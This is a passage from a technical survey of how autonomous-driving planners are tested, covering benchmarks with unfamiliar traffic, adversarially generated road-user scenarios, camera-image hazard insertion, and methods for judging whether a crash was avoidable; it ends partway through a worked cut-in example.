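Every planner scored lowest when it faced both the errors and the new cities, but the errors lowered each planner's score by fewer points in the new cities than on nuPlan. PDM-Closed lost 22 points (24% of its score) on nuPlan and 7 points (15%) in the new cities. The drop was probably smaller there because a scenario that already scores zero cannot lose more points. The combined effect is smaller than the sum of the two separate effects, although Canevaro and colleagues describe the errors as compounding the difficulty of the new cities.

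### Closed-loop training at dense junctions

Yadav and Meisen (2026) separately tested closed-loop training, one of the suggested reasons for CaRL's resilience. They trained two versions of the same network in *Goal-Oriented Reactive Simulation for Closed-Loop Trajectory Prediction*. The open-loop version learned only from recorded situations. The closed-loop version also drove itself forward in simulation, 2 seconds at a time, and learned to return to the human's path from wherever it ended up.

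They then let both versions drive for 6 seconds among road users that repeated their recorded movements. They varied how often the network made a new plan, from once per drive to every half second. One test site was a busy junction in Frankfurt that a drone had filmed. For comparison, they used nuScenes, a dataset recorded from cars. The table gives the percentage of drives with a collision.

| Time between plans | 6 s | 2 s | 1 s | 0.5 s |
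|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frankfurt, open-loop training | 1.4 | 3.2 | 10.1 | 14.0 |
| Frankfurt, closed-loop training | 1.3 | 1.3 | 2.1 | 5.8 |
| nuScenes, open-loop training | 3.0 | 2.5 | 2.7 | 4.0 |
| nuScenes, closed-loop training | 2.9 | 2.2 | 2.0 | 3.1 |

With a single 6-second plan, both versions collided less often at the Frankfurt junction than on nuScenes, so the busy junction was not especially dangerous for a plan that started from a recorded position. Collisions became a problem with frequent replanning, which gave small errors more chances to compound, and a busy junction probably leaves less room for those errors. Closed-loop training reduced the problem but did not remove it, as the 5.8% collision rate was still more than four times the rate at 2 seconds.

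The same pattern appeared at three junctions not in the training data. When the planner replanned every half second, closed-loop training cut the collision rate from 10.0% to 4.6% in Kronach, from 16.6% to 7.4% at another Frankfurt junction, and by about 2 percentage points in Wuppertal.

This experiment isolates the effect of the training method, because the network and the test drives were otherwise the same. Its results can't be attributed to density alone, because the junctions differ from nuScenes in much more than the number of road users. The network also receives no route, so it is closer to a predictor of the car's own path than to a complete planner.

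### Same scenes, different drivers

Another way to make traffic less familiar is to keep the scene and change how the other drivers behave. *nuPlan-R* (Peng, Yao et al., 2025) replaces the IDM cars in nuPlan's reactive traffic with a diffusion model that generates more human-like movements. IDM cars never leave the centre line of their lane, so at a junction one may drive straight into the ego vehicle's path where a human would slow down or steer around it. The diffusion model controls the road users most likely to affect the ego vehicle, judged by distance, relative speed and heading, while the rest repeat their recorded movements.

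Replacing IDM traffic with learned traffic moved PlanTF and Diffusion Planner ahead of PDM-Closed on a set of hard nuPlan scenarios. PDM-Closed fell from 75.2 to 67.3, while PlanTF rose from 60.3 to 73.4 and Diffusion Planner from 68.8 to 75.7. On a random set of scenarios, PDM-Closed lost only 1 point and stayed ahead. The recorded human drive gained 17 points on the hard set, which suggests that IDM traffic had been lowering the scores of normal driving.

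The learned traffic may have its own bias. Planners that copy human driving could find it easy to drive among cars that do the same, just as IDM-based planners have an advantage among IDM cars. The choice of hard scenarios also matters. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (Distelzweig, Janjoš et al., 2026) points out that the scenarios in that set were selected by how PDM-Closed performed.

Distelzweig and colleagues built a benchmark, BehaviorBench, with eight kinds of traffic. These include IDM cars, replayed recordings, a model that imitates recorded traffic, and cars trained by reinforcement learning, some of which drive aggressively or cautiously. The benchmark has two sets of 1,000 scenarios from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, one chosen at random and the other for its interactions.

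For the interactive set, the researchers ranked scenarios by features such as how many other road users crossed the ego vehicle's path, how long the ego vehicle spent close to a collision, and how sharply it had to brake or steer near others. The number of road users within 40 m has a weight of only 0.10 in the ranking, so although the interactive scenes are often more crowded than the random ones, they also differ in many other ways.

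In IDM traffic, PDM-Closed scored 63.7 on the random set and 24.0 on the interactive set, while a planner trained by reinforcement learning scored 58.8 and 46.7. In all eight kinds of traffic, PDM-Closed scored higher on the random set and the reinforcement learning planner scored higher on the interactive set. PDM-Closed cannot change lanes, so it often fails to reach its goal when it has to negotiate for space.

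This reinforcement-learning planner trained only among copies of itself and performed much worse in other traffic. It caused almost no collisions among its copies, but its at-fault collision rate was about ten times as high among IDM cars, and that gap did not close steadily over 100 billion training steps. On the interactive set, it scored 59.5 among its copies and 38.8 among replayed recordings.

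Reinforcement learning therefore does not guarantee the resilience that CaRL showed in Shift & Drift. CaRL had trained with replayed and IDM traffic, and Shift & Drift tested it in new cities but with the same two kinds of traffic. It could perform worse with other kinds.

Distelzweig and colleagues combined the two planners by letting PDM-Closed drive until all 15 of its candidates scored zero, when it would normally freeze, and then handing control to the reinforcement-learning planner. In IDM traffic, the combination scored 65.8 on the random set and 48.5 on the interactive one, better than either planner alone. The simulator has no traffic lights or stop signs, so none of these scores measure how well the planners obey them.

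### Adding objects to an unchanged scene

Measuring how extra objects affect a planner requires adding them while keeping everything else the same. Of the benchmarks described here, only *Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) does something like this. It contains 100 pairs of short routes in CARLA. Both routes in a pair have the same roads, starting points and traffic, but one uses a standard CARLA scenario and the other has a single deliberate change, such as an animal crossing the road instead of a pedestrian.

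In tests of seven learned driving models, most of them end-to-end, the changes cut the success rate by an average of 22.8% in relative terms, or about 15 percentage points. PlanT 2.0 had the largest drop, from 85% to 58%. It receives the true positions of objects from the simulator, so perception errors cannot explain its failures.

The size of the drop depended on the kind of change. For the four strongest models, the harmonic mean of the Driving Score and the success rate fell by 54% in scenes that called for unfamiliar behaviour, such as stopping at a completely blocked road or staying behind people walking in the lane. It fell by 34% when the car had to steer around obstacles that looked or were arranged differently from those in training, and by 7% when the car only had to slow down or stop for something unfamiliar.

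Some failures show that the models had learned cues specific to CARLA. PlanT 2.0 passed a construction site perfectly when traffic cones stood beside it, but scored zero when the researchers removed the cones and left the large warning sign.

One group of pairs adds objects that should not affect the drive, such as cones in a neighbouring lane or a crowd on the pavement, and so comes close to a controlled test of extra objects. These additions did the least harm of all the changes, and most models drove almost as well as before. PlanT 2.0 and SimLingo, a model that also processes language, slowed by about 10% on average. PlanT 2.0 also swerved widely around a mailbox on the centre line, probably because the mailbox resembled the cones of a construction site.

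Even these pairs only compare a scene with and without added objects, and those objects stay out of the car's way. To measure how crowding affects driving, a benchmark would need to test planners on the same street with, say, 5, 10 and 20 pedestrians who might step into the road. None of these benchmarks increases the number of road users in steps.

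## Tests with unpredictable or hostile road users

In most of the tests described so far, the other road users behaved normally. Reckless cut-ins and sudden braking are rare in recorded traffic and in random simulation, so researchers use search methods to generate them. An unconstrained search would drive every nearby vehicle into the ego vehicle, a situation that no planner could avoid and that would not occur in real traffic. The methods below differ mainly in how they prevent this.

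### Rewarding the traffic for a likely crash

Adaptive stress testing treats the traffic as an agent and rewards it for causing a crash while behaving as ordinarily as possible. Researchers first applied it to aircraft collision-avoidance software. Koren, Alsaif and colleagues (2019) adapted it to cars in *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles*.

In their example, a car approaches a pedestrian crossing at about 11 m/s while a pedestrian walks towards the road at 1.4 m/s. The car follows a version of IDM that treats the nearest pedestrian on the road as a vehicle to stop behind, and ignores anyone still on the kerb. The researchers knew that this driver was unsafe and wanted to see whether the method would expose it. The search is a Markov decision process, in which an agent repeatedly picks an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state. One step goes as follows:

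1. The search picks the pedestrian's acceleration and the errors in the car's measurements of the pedestrian.
2. The simulator moves the pedestrian and gives the car the distorted measurements, and the car responds.
3. The simulator reports whether a crash occurred and how unusual the chosen action was.
4. The search receives a reward, which it uses to choose better actions in later attempts.

The reward *R* for a step is

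- 0 if the car hits the pedestrian;
- −10,000 − 1,000 × (final distance between car and pedestrian) if time runs out without a crash;
- −log(1 + *M*) at every other step.

*M* is the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an action is from the expected one relative to the usual spread. The expected pedestrian keeps a constant course and speed, and the expected measurement has no error, so every deviation is penalized. The large penalty ranks any path that ends in a crash above any that doesn't, and its distance term guides early attempts towards the car. Among the paths that end in a crash, the one with the lowest total penalty ranks highest.

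Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer (2020), in *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation*, define the goal as finding the most probable failure sequence under a model. The reward in the crossing example only approximates this goal. It penalizes one abrupt deviation with *M* = 9 by log 10 = 2.3, but nine small ones with *M* = 1 by 6.2 in total. Under the normal distribution they assume, a deviation lowers the log-probability by *M*²/2, so the penalties should be 40.5 for the abrupt deviation and 4.5 for the nine small ones. The reward can therefore be higher for a path that is much less likely under the model.

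The search found crashes in all three set-ups, but the car was at fault in only one. In that one, a pedestrian who started 4 m from the centre of the car's lane only had to keep walking to cause a crash, because the car did not respond to anyone on the kerb. In the other two, a pedestrian turned towards the car and walked into it, which gives the designer nothing to fix. Koren and colleagues suggest searching only for crashes that are the car's fault, which requires a formal rule for assigning blame.

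### Searching inside a learned model of traffic

A model in which everyone walks straight ahead is too simple for a busy street. STRIVE, which Rempe, Philion and colleagues introduced in *Generating Useful Accident-Prone Driving Scenarios via a Learned Traffic Prior* (2022), instead uses a neural network trained on recorded traffic. The network represents each vehicle's next 6 seconds as a short list of numbers, which it can turn into a drivable trajectory. It also estimates how probable each list is, given the map and the vehicles' recent motion.

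STRIVE starts from a recorded scene and adjusts these numbers in small steps. Each step brings another vehicle closer to the ego vehicle, while penalties discourage improbable movements, large departures from the recording and crashes among the other vehicles. The search concentrates on whichever vehicle comes closest, rather than on an attacker chosen in advance. It removes most of the probability penalty for that vehicle, because the network's training data contain no collisions and the full penalty made collisions hard to produce. A second search looks for a trajectory that would have avoided the crash, and STRIVE discards the scene if it finds none.

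Rempe and colleagues tested a simple rule-based planner that could not change lanes. It crashed in 27.4% of the modified scenes, compared with 1.2% of the originals. The second search found a way to avoid 87% of the new crashes. Many of these crashes were head-on, and no parameter setting avoided most of those, which suggests that the planner needed to be able to leave its lane.

In *World Models as Adversaries*, Nie, Mei and colleagues (2026) train the traffic model itself to attack the planner. The model works step by step, like the newer prediction models described earlier. A label marks each road user as ordinary or as an attacker, and training rewards the attackers for making the planner's drive less safe or slower. At most two can attack at once. One network picks the main attacker, another proposes a partner, and a third admits the partner only if it predicts that the pair will do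 more harm than the main attacker alone.

When two attackers cooperate, each one's reward should reflect how much it contributed. In an invented example, the planner scores 0.90 when nobody attacks, 0.80 when only car A attacks, 0.85 when only car B does, and 0.40 when both do. B does little harm alone, but the joint attack depends on it. To measure each attacker's contribution, the method reruns the scene with that attacker driving normally. B's contribution is 0.80 − 0.40 = 0.40, A's is 0.85 − 0.40 = 0.45, and the team's is 0.90 − 0.40 = 0.50. Each attacker's reward combines its own contribution with the team's. When Nie and colleagues gave every candidate the same reward, the attacks were weaker and the traffic's displacement error, a measure of realism, was almost eight times as large.

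Seven planners were tested against the attackers in hard nuPlan scenarios. Every planner's score fell, by 1.3 points for PDM-Closed and by 4.2 for Plan-R1, the learned planner that the attackers had trained against. The average fell from 70.2 to 67.5. The attackers mostly hindered progress, lowering progress scores by 3.6 to 6.4 points. Collision scores changed by less than 2 points and improved for two planners.

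### Writing the attack as a specification

Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, generate the attack and a safe response to it, so that every scenario comes with an example of how to avoid the crash. They describe each attack in signal temporal logic, a formal language for statements about how quantities change over time. For a braking lead vehicle, the process works like this:

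1. A language model turns a description in plain English into a specification. One clause requires the lead vehicle to brake harder than 3.5 m/s² for a second, starting between 0.8 and 2 seconds into the scene, so that the ego vehicle would hit it. Each clause names the one vehicle that it may move.
2. A program checks the draft for errors, such as a clause that lets the ego vehicle respond before the attack is visible. The language model gets up to three chances to correct it.
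3. A solver changes the lead vehicle's movement as little as possible to satisfy the clauses, while the ego vehicle stays on its original trajectory.
4. The solver finds the moment when the braking becomes visible, adds a reaction time of 0.6 seconds, and works out the ego vehicle's response from then on. The lead vehicle's movement is now fixed.
5. A monitor checks every clause and rejects the scenario if any of them fails.

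The order of steps 3 and 4 matters because an attack is dangerous if the ego vehicle would crash without reacting. Suppose both vehicles travel at 15 m/s, 20 m apart, and the lead vehicle brakes at 4 m/s². The gap shrinks by 2*t*² metres, so an ego vehicle that does not react crashes after 3.2 seconds, and the attack is dangerous. If the ego vehicle brakes at the same rate after 0.6 seconds, the gap shrinks by 9 m and it stops 11 m behind the lead vehicle.

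The attack fails when measured against the ego vehicle's response. Solving for both vehicles at once would make the lead vehicle brake harder and the ego vehicle respond more strongly, so the attacker would keep adjusting to that response. When Zeng and colleagues tried this, the attacker hit an ego vehicle that did not react in 41% of cut-ins, compared with at most 1% under the original order. They specify that a cut-in should leave a dangerously short gap without such a collision.

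A solver can also cancel the attack if the ego vehicle's safety clauses are allowed to move the attacker, because the easiest way to make the ego vehicle safe is to move the attacker away. When the researchers removed the rule that each clause moves only one vehicle, the share of valid scenarios fell from 71% to 1% of 400 attempts.

The language model's part is less reliable. The checker rejected 111 of the first 698 drafts. After repairs, the method produced at least one valid scenario for 11 of the 16 crash types tried, but only one for four of those 11. Across six language models, the specifications gave 152 valid scenarios in 698 attempts, while code the same models wrote for the same purpose gave 100. The comparison the researchers fixed in advance showed an advantage of only 4 percentage points for the specifications (95% interval −8 to +14).

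### How often planners fail

Zeng and colleagues tested planners on 100 valid attack scenarios from each of the nuScenes and CommonRoad collections, and on the same scenes without the attacks. The scenarios used four types of attack, with settings the researchers had chosen during development. A planner failed if it caused a collision or left the drivable area. The table gives failure rates in per cent, with 95% intervals in brackets.

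| Collection | Planner | Original scene | With attack | Increase (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nuScenes | Diffusion Planner | 0 (0–1) | 6 (2–10) | 5 (2–10) |
| nuScenes | Flow Planner | 2 (0–5) | 17 (11–24) | 15 (9–21) |
| CommonRoad | Diffusion Planner | 3 (0–7) | 13 (8–20) | 10 (3–18) |
| CommonRoad | Flow Planner | 4 (1–8) | 18 (8–28) | 15 (5–25) |
| CommonRoad | Simple reactive planner | 1 (0–4) | 8 (3–14) | 7 (2–12) |

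Almost all the extra failures of the two learned planners, Diffusion Planner and Flow Planner, were collisions with the attacker. The low failure rates on the original CommonRoad scenes are weak evidence about ordinary driving, because the ego vehicle's original trajectory in those scenes was Diffusion Planner's own plan, and the researchers kept only scenes in which that plan was safe.

The attacks were also mild. In the nuScenes braking scenarios, half of the valid ones needed a deceleration of no more than 0.5 m/s² to avoid the crash. Zeng and colleagues then made the attacks harder by requiring that the ego vehicle need more than 4 m/s² to stop behind the attacker. The deceleration that actually avoids a crash within the 5-second scenario is lower, with a median of 2 m/s² in the nuScenes braking scenarios. Failure rates rose as follows (in per cent, mild to hard):

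| Attack | Diffusion Planner | Flow Planner |
|---|---|---|
| Braking, nuScenes | 8 to 11 | 13 to 42 |
| Braking, CommonRoad | 9 to 28 | 14 to 57 |
| Cut-in, nuScenes | 2 to 15 | 9 to 58 |

The gap between the planners is much wider under the hard attacks. Failure rates are also a poor way to compare generators, because some generators' attacks are more severe than others'. A rival generator made Flow Planner fail on 46% of its nuScenes scenarios, but it moved its attackers a median of 24 m from their original paths, compared with a median of 9 m for Zeng and colleagues' method.

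### Training on the attacks

Zeng and colleagues also added their scenarios to Diffusion Planner's training data and tested the resulting planner on 616 new attacks. They varied the safe response that the planner learned to copy. In one version, the ego vehicle kept at least 1.5 seconds behind the attacker. The last column covers the same scenes without attacks. It compares how far each planner travelled, as a share of the recorded driver's distance, with the result for the planner trained without the added scenes.

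| Added training data | Failures under attack | Change in distance without attacks (points) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.8% | – |
| Original scenes | 40.5% | +1.3 |
| Attacks with the default response | 34.0% | −1.1 |
| Attacks with a 1.5 s following distance | 26.7% | −3.7 |
| Same, with harder braking attacks | 24.2% | −4.2 |
| Rival generator, 1.5 s following distance | 21.7% | −4.5 |

The default response cut failures by only 2.8 points (interval 1.0 to 4.2), which is probably an overestimate because the researchers chose many of the test scenes for being hard for the planner trained without added data. Keeping a longer following distance cut failures by a further 7.3 points (5.3 to 10.1). The rival generator did at least as well once its responses kept a similar distance, so much of the benefit came from teaching the planner to follow at a greater distance, which also made it drive more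 slowly.

Rempe and colleagues found the same trade-off in earlier work. Tuning their rule-based planner on ordinary and dangerous scenes together cut its crash rate from 68.6% to 51.4% in the dangerous scenes but raised it from 4.6% to 6.0% in the ordinary ones. Adding a separate mode for dangerous situations kept most of the improvement, with a crash rate of 54.3% in the dangerous scenes, and avoided the extra crashes in ordinary traffic.

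Nie and colleagues limited how much training could change Plan-R1's normal driving. Plan-R1's score on hard nuPlan scenarios rose from 77.5 to 80.1 in non-reactive traffic, and its scores on randomly chosen scenarios held steady or rose slightly. On InterPlan, which adds jaywalkers, accident sites and other hazards to nuPlan, its score rose from 56.6 to 58.7. PDM-Closed, which had no such training, scored 69.6 on InterPlan.

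### Are the attacks realistic?

The main objection to these tests is that a planner may be failing against unrealistic drivers. Each method has some check on plausibility. Rempe and colleagues compared STRIVE with a version that had no learned traffic model and steered one attacker directly. STRIVE's attackers accelerated about half as hard (0.98 against 2.00 m/s² on average), left the drivable area less often (10.8% against 16.5% of scenes) and stayed closer to recorded trajectories. But they still left the drivable area in about one scene in nine, and STRIVE relaxes its penalty on improbable motion for the attacker.

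Zeng and colleagues had a similar problem. They first tried to guide a diffusion model towards an attack while it was generating the traffic, but each further step pulled the vehicles back towards normal driving. They therefore changed the traffic after the model had finished, keeping the changes small and within physical limits to keep the traffic plausible. The attackers' accelerations would have to shift by an average of 0.89 m/s² on nuScenes and 1.08 m/s² on CommonRoad to match those in the recordings. By the same measure, two random halves of the recordings differ by 0.15 and 0.10 m/s².

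A strict feasibility check weakens the attack. In Nie and colleagues' simulations, the check returned about half of the traffic model's proposed movements to normal driving during attacks, compared with about 6% without an attack. This may be one reason the planners' scores fell so little. More aggressive searches disrupted the planner more but produced less realistic traffic.

This conflict is hard to avoid because a model of normal traffic will rate almost any attack as improbable. The checks can rule out cars that jump sideways or brake harder than their tyres allow, but they can't show how often a real driver cuts in and then stops dead. Adaptive stress testing comes closest to estimating that frequency, but its probabilities depend on the accuracy of its pedestrian model, and its search can miss the most likely failure. A failure rate of 13% on generated scenarios therefore cannot be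 converted into crashes per kilometre. The tests can still show which planner copes better with the same attack, and whether a planner reacts to a braking car at all.

### Hazards added to camera images

Testers can avoid much of this difficulty by using a hazard with very simple behavior. *ReactBench-AD* (Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues, 2026) puts a standing pedestrian, a crossing pedestrian or a stationary car into real camera images, directly in the ego vehicle's path. It tests six end-to-end models. Four build on models trained on images and text, and the other two, DriveWAM and SimWAM, build on video generators.

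The researchers placed the object in the recorded drive where the car's front bumper would be 0.5, 1, 1.5 or 2 seconds later. They drew the object and its shadow into every camera view and earlier frame that the model receives, and changed nothing else. They ran the model once on the original images and once on the edited images, and scored both plans in the scene with the hazard. The difference in the share of safe plans is the effect of seeing the hazard. The table shows this difference in percentage points for the 3,228 scenes from NAVSIM, with the hazard 2 seconds ahead.

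| Model | Crossing pedestrian | Standing pedestrian | Stationary car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 8.7 | 17.6 | 28.8 |
| Alpamayo 2 | 8.4 | 12.3 | 22.4 |
| DriveWAM | 0.1 | 2.1 | 5.6 |
| AutoVLA | 0.9 | 1.0 | 3.3 |
| SimWAM | 0.2 | 0.7 | 2.3 |
| ReCogDrive | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1.9 |

Having the hazard in the images barely helped the four models trained on NAVSIM. When they crashed, their impact speed was less than 2 km/h lower than it would have been without the hazard in the images. Adding a crossing pedestrian to the images shifted 35% of AutoVLA's plans by less than 5 cm on average. Excluding cases where even full braking could not have prevented the crash made little difference.

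The two Alpamayo models did better on scenes from the kind of data they were trained on, but even in the best case 62% of Alpamayo 1.5's plans were unsafe. These models write out their reasoning before they plan. When a pedestrian was in the road, they usually mentioned the pedestrian and wrote that the car should slow or stop, but most of their plans braked too little. So poor detection does not explain most of these failures.

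The test has artificial features too. The car's recent motion comes from a drive on a clear road, so it approaches a standing pedestrian without having slowed down. The test is also open-loop and scores a single 4-second plan, so a model that would have braked in its next plan gets no credit.

More training on normal driving seemed to make the problem worse. Over ReCogDrive's three training stages, its NAVSIM score rose from 84.1 to 90.8, while the benefit of seeing a stationary car fell from 10.4 to 3.3 points at speeds below 20 km/h. Theodoridis and colleagues trained the second-stage model on edited scenes, giving it braking trajectories to copy, along with ordinary drives and scenes in which the object stood safely off the car's path. After only 276 training steps, the average benefit of seeing a hazard rose from 0.5 to 41.4 points, and the NAVSIM score fell only from 86.2 to 86.0.

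The model also showed the new behaviour with animals, which the added training scenes did not contain, and in unedited photographs. In 308 real scenes with a nearly stationary vehicle ahead, the researchers changed only the speed reported to the model, to make a crash imminent. The share of safe plans in these scenes rose from 6.8% before the added training to 54.2% after it.

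## Deciding whether a crash could have been avoided

A collision with a pedestrian is a planner's mistake only if another manoeuvre would have avoided it. Testers need to check whether one existed, or they will mark planners down for unavoidable crashes. A planner also needs to make this check while driving, because it should switch from avoiding a crash to limiting the harm only when no manoeuvre can prevent the crash.

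Zhao, Yurtsever and colleagues (2022), in *Formal Certification Methods for Automated Vehicle Safety Assessment*, point out that a car can switch from avoiding a crash to preparing for one too early, when it could still have avoided the impact, or too late, when it has lost time it needed to prepare. Since 2021, Germany's Road Traffic Act has required automated cars to have an accident prevention system that puts human life first when some damage is unavoidable. Zhao and colleagues argue that applying this rule requires a formal way to decide what is avoidable.

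### Inevitable collision states

An inevitable collision state is one from which the vehicle will eventually hit something whatever it does. The concept comes from robotics, where *Inevitable collision states* introduced it. A state here includes speed and heading as well as position. Althoff, Althoff and colleagues, in *Probabilistic Collision State Checker for Crowded Environments*, restate the definition formally. A state is an inevitable collision state if

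for every control sequence *u* there are a time *t* and an object *i* such that *A*(*u*, *t*) ∩ *B*ᵢ(*t*) ≠ ∅.

*A*(*u*, *t*) is the area the vehicle covers at time *t* if it follows *u*, and *B*ᵢ(*t*) is the area that object *i* covers at that time. The condition on the right means that the two areas overlap. The crash is avoidable if at least one control sequence never leads to an overlap.

Whether a crash could have been avoided depends on the vehicle's limits. Suppose a car drives at 15 m/s towards a wall too wide to steer around. On a dry road where it can brake at 8 m/s², the crash is inevitable once the car is 14 m away. On a wet road that allows only 4 m/s², it is inevitable from 28 m. *The region of inevitable collision* (LaValle, 2020) explains that this distance grows with the square of speed, so at 30 m/s on the dry road it is 56 m.

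The answer also depends on how far ahead the check simulates. The definition has no time limit, but practical checks do. If the car is travelling at 30 m/s and the wall is 50 m away, the car covers 44 m in 2 seconds of full braking, so a check with a 2-second horizon finds no crash. Half a second later, the car hits the wall at 10 m/s.

The hardest part is predicting what others will do. The definition assumes that everyone's future movements are certain, but in traffic they never are. A planner that assumes anyone might do anything runs into the freezing problem in a crowd, so Althoff and colleagues replace the yes-or-no answer with the probability of a collision if the vehicle makes its best manoeuvre. That probability is lower if the model includes people's efforts to get out of the way, so it still depends on an assumption about how they will react.

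Althoff and colleagues check a limited set of braking manoeuvres that end at a standstill, since nobody can check infinitely many. When the movements of other road users are certain, finding an escape shows that the crash was avoidable, but if the check finds none, an untested manoeuvre might still have worked.

### Reachability analysis

Reachability analysis computes, step by step, every state the car can reach without hitting anything, given its steering and braking limits. If no state is left, the crash is inevitable. Ghodsi and colleagues count paths on a grid, a simple version of this analysis that can miss a narrow gap.

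To prove that a crash is inevitable, the computed set must be certain to include every state the car can reach without colliding. If this set becomes empty, the car cannot avoid the crash. If some states remain, the crash may still be inevitable, because the real car may be unable to reach them. Lawitzky, Nicklas and colleagues (2014), in *Determining states of inevitable collision using reachability analysis*, enlarge the obstacles in the state space instead of testing a sample of manoeuvres. Their example algorithm is for surroundings that do not move.

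Reachability analysis can run while a car drives. Musau, Hamilton and colleagues (2022), in *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability*, used it on a one-tenth-scale racing car. They computed where the car could end up under its current command, and where an opponent would be if it kept its speed and direction. When these sets of positions overlapped, a simpler safety controller took over. This check can trigger an evasive manoeuvre, but it cannot show that a crash is unavoidable, because other commands might still be safe.

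### Searching for an escape in recorded traffic

*Evaluation of automated driving system safety metrics with logged vehicle trajectory data* (Yan, Feng and colleagues, 2024) uses recordings of drives, instead of predictions of what other vehicles will do, to find the moment when a crash became unavoidable. At each time step, a solver searches for 2 seconds of braking, accelerating and steering that would keep the ego vehicle clear of the other vehicles, which follow their recorded paths. The solver limits braking and steering together because both use the tyres' grip. If it finds no solution, the researchers class the crash as unavoidable from that moment.

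The method can wrongly classify a crash as unavoidable or as avoidable. Yan and colleagues represent each vehicle by three circles, which together measure 6.1 m by 2.6 m for a 5 m by 2 m car, so the solver may reject a tight escape that would have worked. However, the basic version lets the car leave the road. It also gives the car perfect foresight and no reaction time, so it can accept an escape that no planner would have had reason to choose.

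Yan and colleagues used the results to judge three warning measures on 5,050 simulated motorway drives, 50 of which ended in a crash. In one crash, another car cut in. When the crash became unavoidable, a measure that assumed the other car would hold its speed and heading gave no alarm, because on that assumption the ego vehicle could still escape into the next lane. The other car actually cut in more sharply than assumed. Time to collision gave no alarm either, because the other car was not yet in the ego vehicle's lane. Only the third measure, which assumes the worst possible behaviour, raised an alarm.

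Because the third measure assumes the worst, it also gave alarms in two harmless situations, when the ego vehicle overtook a car and when a car moved into the lane next to it. Over all the drives, it caught more dangerous moments than the other two measures but generally gave a higher share of false alarms.

### Replaying the crash with a different planner

A simulator can also rewind to before a crash and rerun the planner with other settings. Nishiyama, Ynocente Castro and colleagues (2020) did this in *Discovering Avoidable Planner Failures of Autonomous Vehicles using Counterfactual Analysis*, using a version of IDM with three adjustable settings. The planner drove through junctions with two other cars, for which the researchers had trained 50 driving styles.

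After each crash, the researchers rewound the simulation by 2 seconds and tried up to 100 combinations of settings. If none avoided the crash, they had a separate safety policy drive the car. At every step, this policy samples 30 actions and chooses the one with the lowest estimated risk of a crash. The other cars respond anew in each rerun, unlike those in Yan and colleagues' recordings. The table gives the results of 15,000 tests per scene.

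| Scene | Crashes | Avoided with other settings | Avoided only by the safety policy | Not avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oncoming car turns across the road | 153 | 75 | 63 | 15 |
| Car crosses from the side | 235 | 102 | 53 | 80 |

A developer can also learn from a successful rerun what to change. In one crash the planner braked for a car that had stopped in the middle of a turn, then accelerated into it, because the stopped car had fallen outside the narrow angle the planner checked. A wider angle would probably have prevented the crash, though it could make the planner drive worse elsewhere.

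The "not avoided" column is less certain, because a failed search does not prove that no escape existed. Here, though, the ego vehicle drove at no more than 2 m/s and could brake at 1 m/s², so it always had time to stop. In most of the 95 remaining cases, stopping probably didn't help because another car drove into the ego vehicle. Nishiyama and colleagues found crashes in which a car left its course and headed straight for the ego vehicle. Rewinding further would make more crashes avoidable.

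### A braking rule

Theodoridis and colleagues use a much simpler rule in ReactBench-AD, the benchmark that inserts hazards into camera images. They call a crash unavoidable if no constant braking rate up to 8 m/s² would keep the car, following its recorded path, from an at-fault collision with the inserted object. By this rule, crashes were unavoidable in 22% of the NAVSIM scenes and 28% of the scenes from the second dataset when the object was half a second ahead. No crashes were unavoidable when it was 1 second or more ahead.

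The sharp boundary follows from the braking distance. A car at speed *v* that would reach a standing object in *τ* seconds is *vτ* metres away from it, and braking at 8 m/s² it needs *v*²/(2 × 8) metres to stop. It can therefore stop in time if *v* is at most 16*τ*, which is 8 m/s (29 km/h) when *τ* is half a second and 16 m/s (58 km/h) when *τ* is one second. No car in the benchmark was going faster than 40 km/h, so every car could have stopped for a standing object one second away.

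The rule allows no reaction time. If the brakes took half a second to take effect, as in the stopping example at the start, every car with half a second's notice would hit a standing object. The 29 km/h limit would then apply to the scenes with 1 second's notice. The rule also ignores steering, which would prevent some of the crashes it counts as unavoidable. Excluding the unavoidable scenes changed the benchmark's results by at most 0.2 percentage points.

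### Human reference drivers

Regulators and companies often compare the car with a careful human. *UN Regulation No. 157*, from the UN's Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), covers systems that keep a car in its lane. It classifies dangerous cut-ins and similar events as preventable or unpreventable based on whether a simulated "competent and careful" driver would avoid a crash. The regulation offers two models of this driver, neither of which includes steering.

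| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| What starts the clock in a cut-in | Other car's centre is more than 0.375 m from the centre of its lane | Distances and speeds indicate a risk of collision |
| Delay before braking | 0.4 s to judge the risk, then 0.75 s | 0.75 s |
| Braking | 0.774 g (7.6 m/s²), reached in 0.6 s | Up to 6 m/s², depending on the risk |

Model 1 brakes harder, but Model 2 can start braking earlier and more gently as a precaution. UNECE expects automated systems to prevent some crashes that count as unpreventable for a human, so a crash labeled unpreventable was not necessarily physically inevitable.

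*Validation of human benchmark models for automated driving system approval* tested both models in simulation on 38 real cut-in near-crashes from a study of everyday driving. One model generally braked later than the human drivers and crashed in three cases where they had not. The other tended to brake much earlier than they did. A regulator using the first model would excuse an automated car for some crashes that ordinary drivers avoided.

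Waymo, which operates driverless taxis, compares its software with a model called NIEON, for "non-impaired, with eyes always on the conflict". Waymo (2022) describes it as an ideal state for a human driver. According to The Robot Report, a robotics news site, NIEON's response time is counted from the moment something surprises the driver and varies with how the situation develops. Another model supplies the evasive manoeuvre. In June 2026 Waymo (2026) presented a successor called ReD, developed with TU Delft. Waymo says ReD models human crash avoidance more realistically.

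In simulations of fatal crashes reconstructed from Chandler, Arizona, NIEON, a model of an ideal human driver, prevented the crash in 10 of 16 conflicts and the company's software did so in 12. At least two of the crashes that NIEON could not prevent were therefore avoidable. NIEON starts each conflict at the automated car's speed and position, so the comparison covers only the response and would not show that the car had been going too fast for the street.

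### One cut-in, several verdicts

Suppose the ego vehicle is travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h) when a car travelling at 10 m/s moves into its lane 15 m ahead. For simplicity, assume that the other car blocks the lane immediately and that all times are measured from that moment. The table shows the smallest gap at which braking alone prevents the crash.

| Who brakes | Other car keeps its speed | Other car brakes to a stop at 7 m/s² |
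|---|---|---|
| Braking rule (8 m/s² at once) | 6.3 m | 17.9 m |
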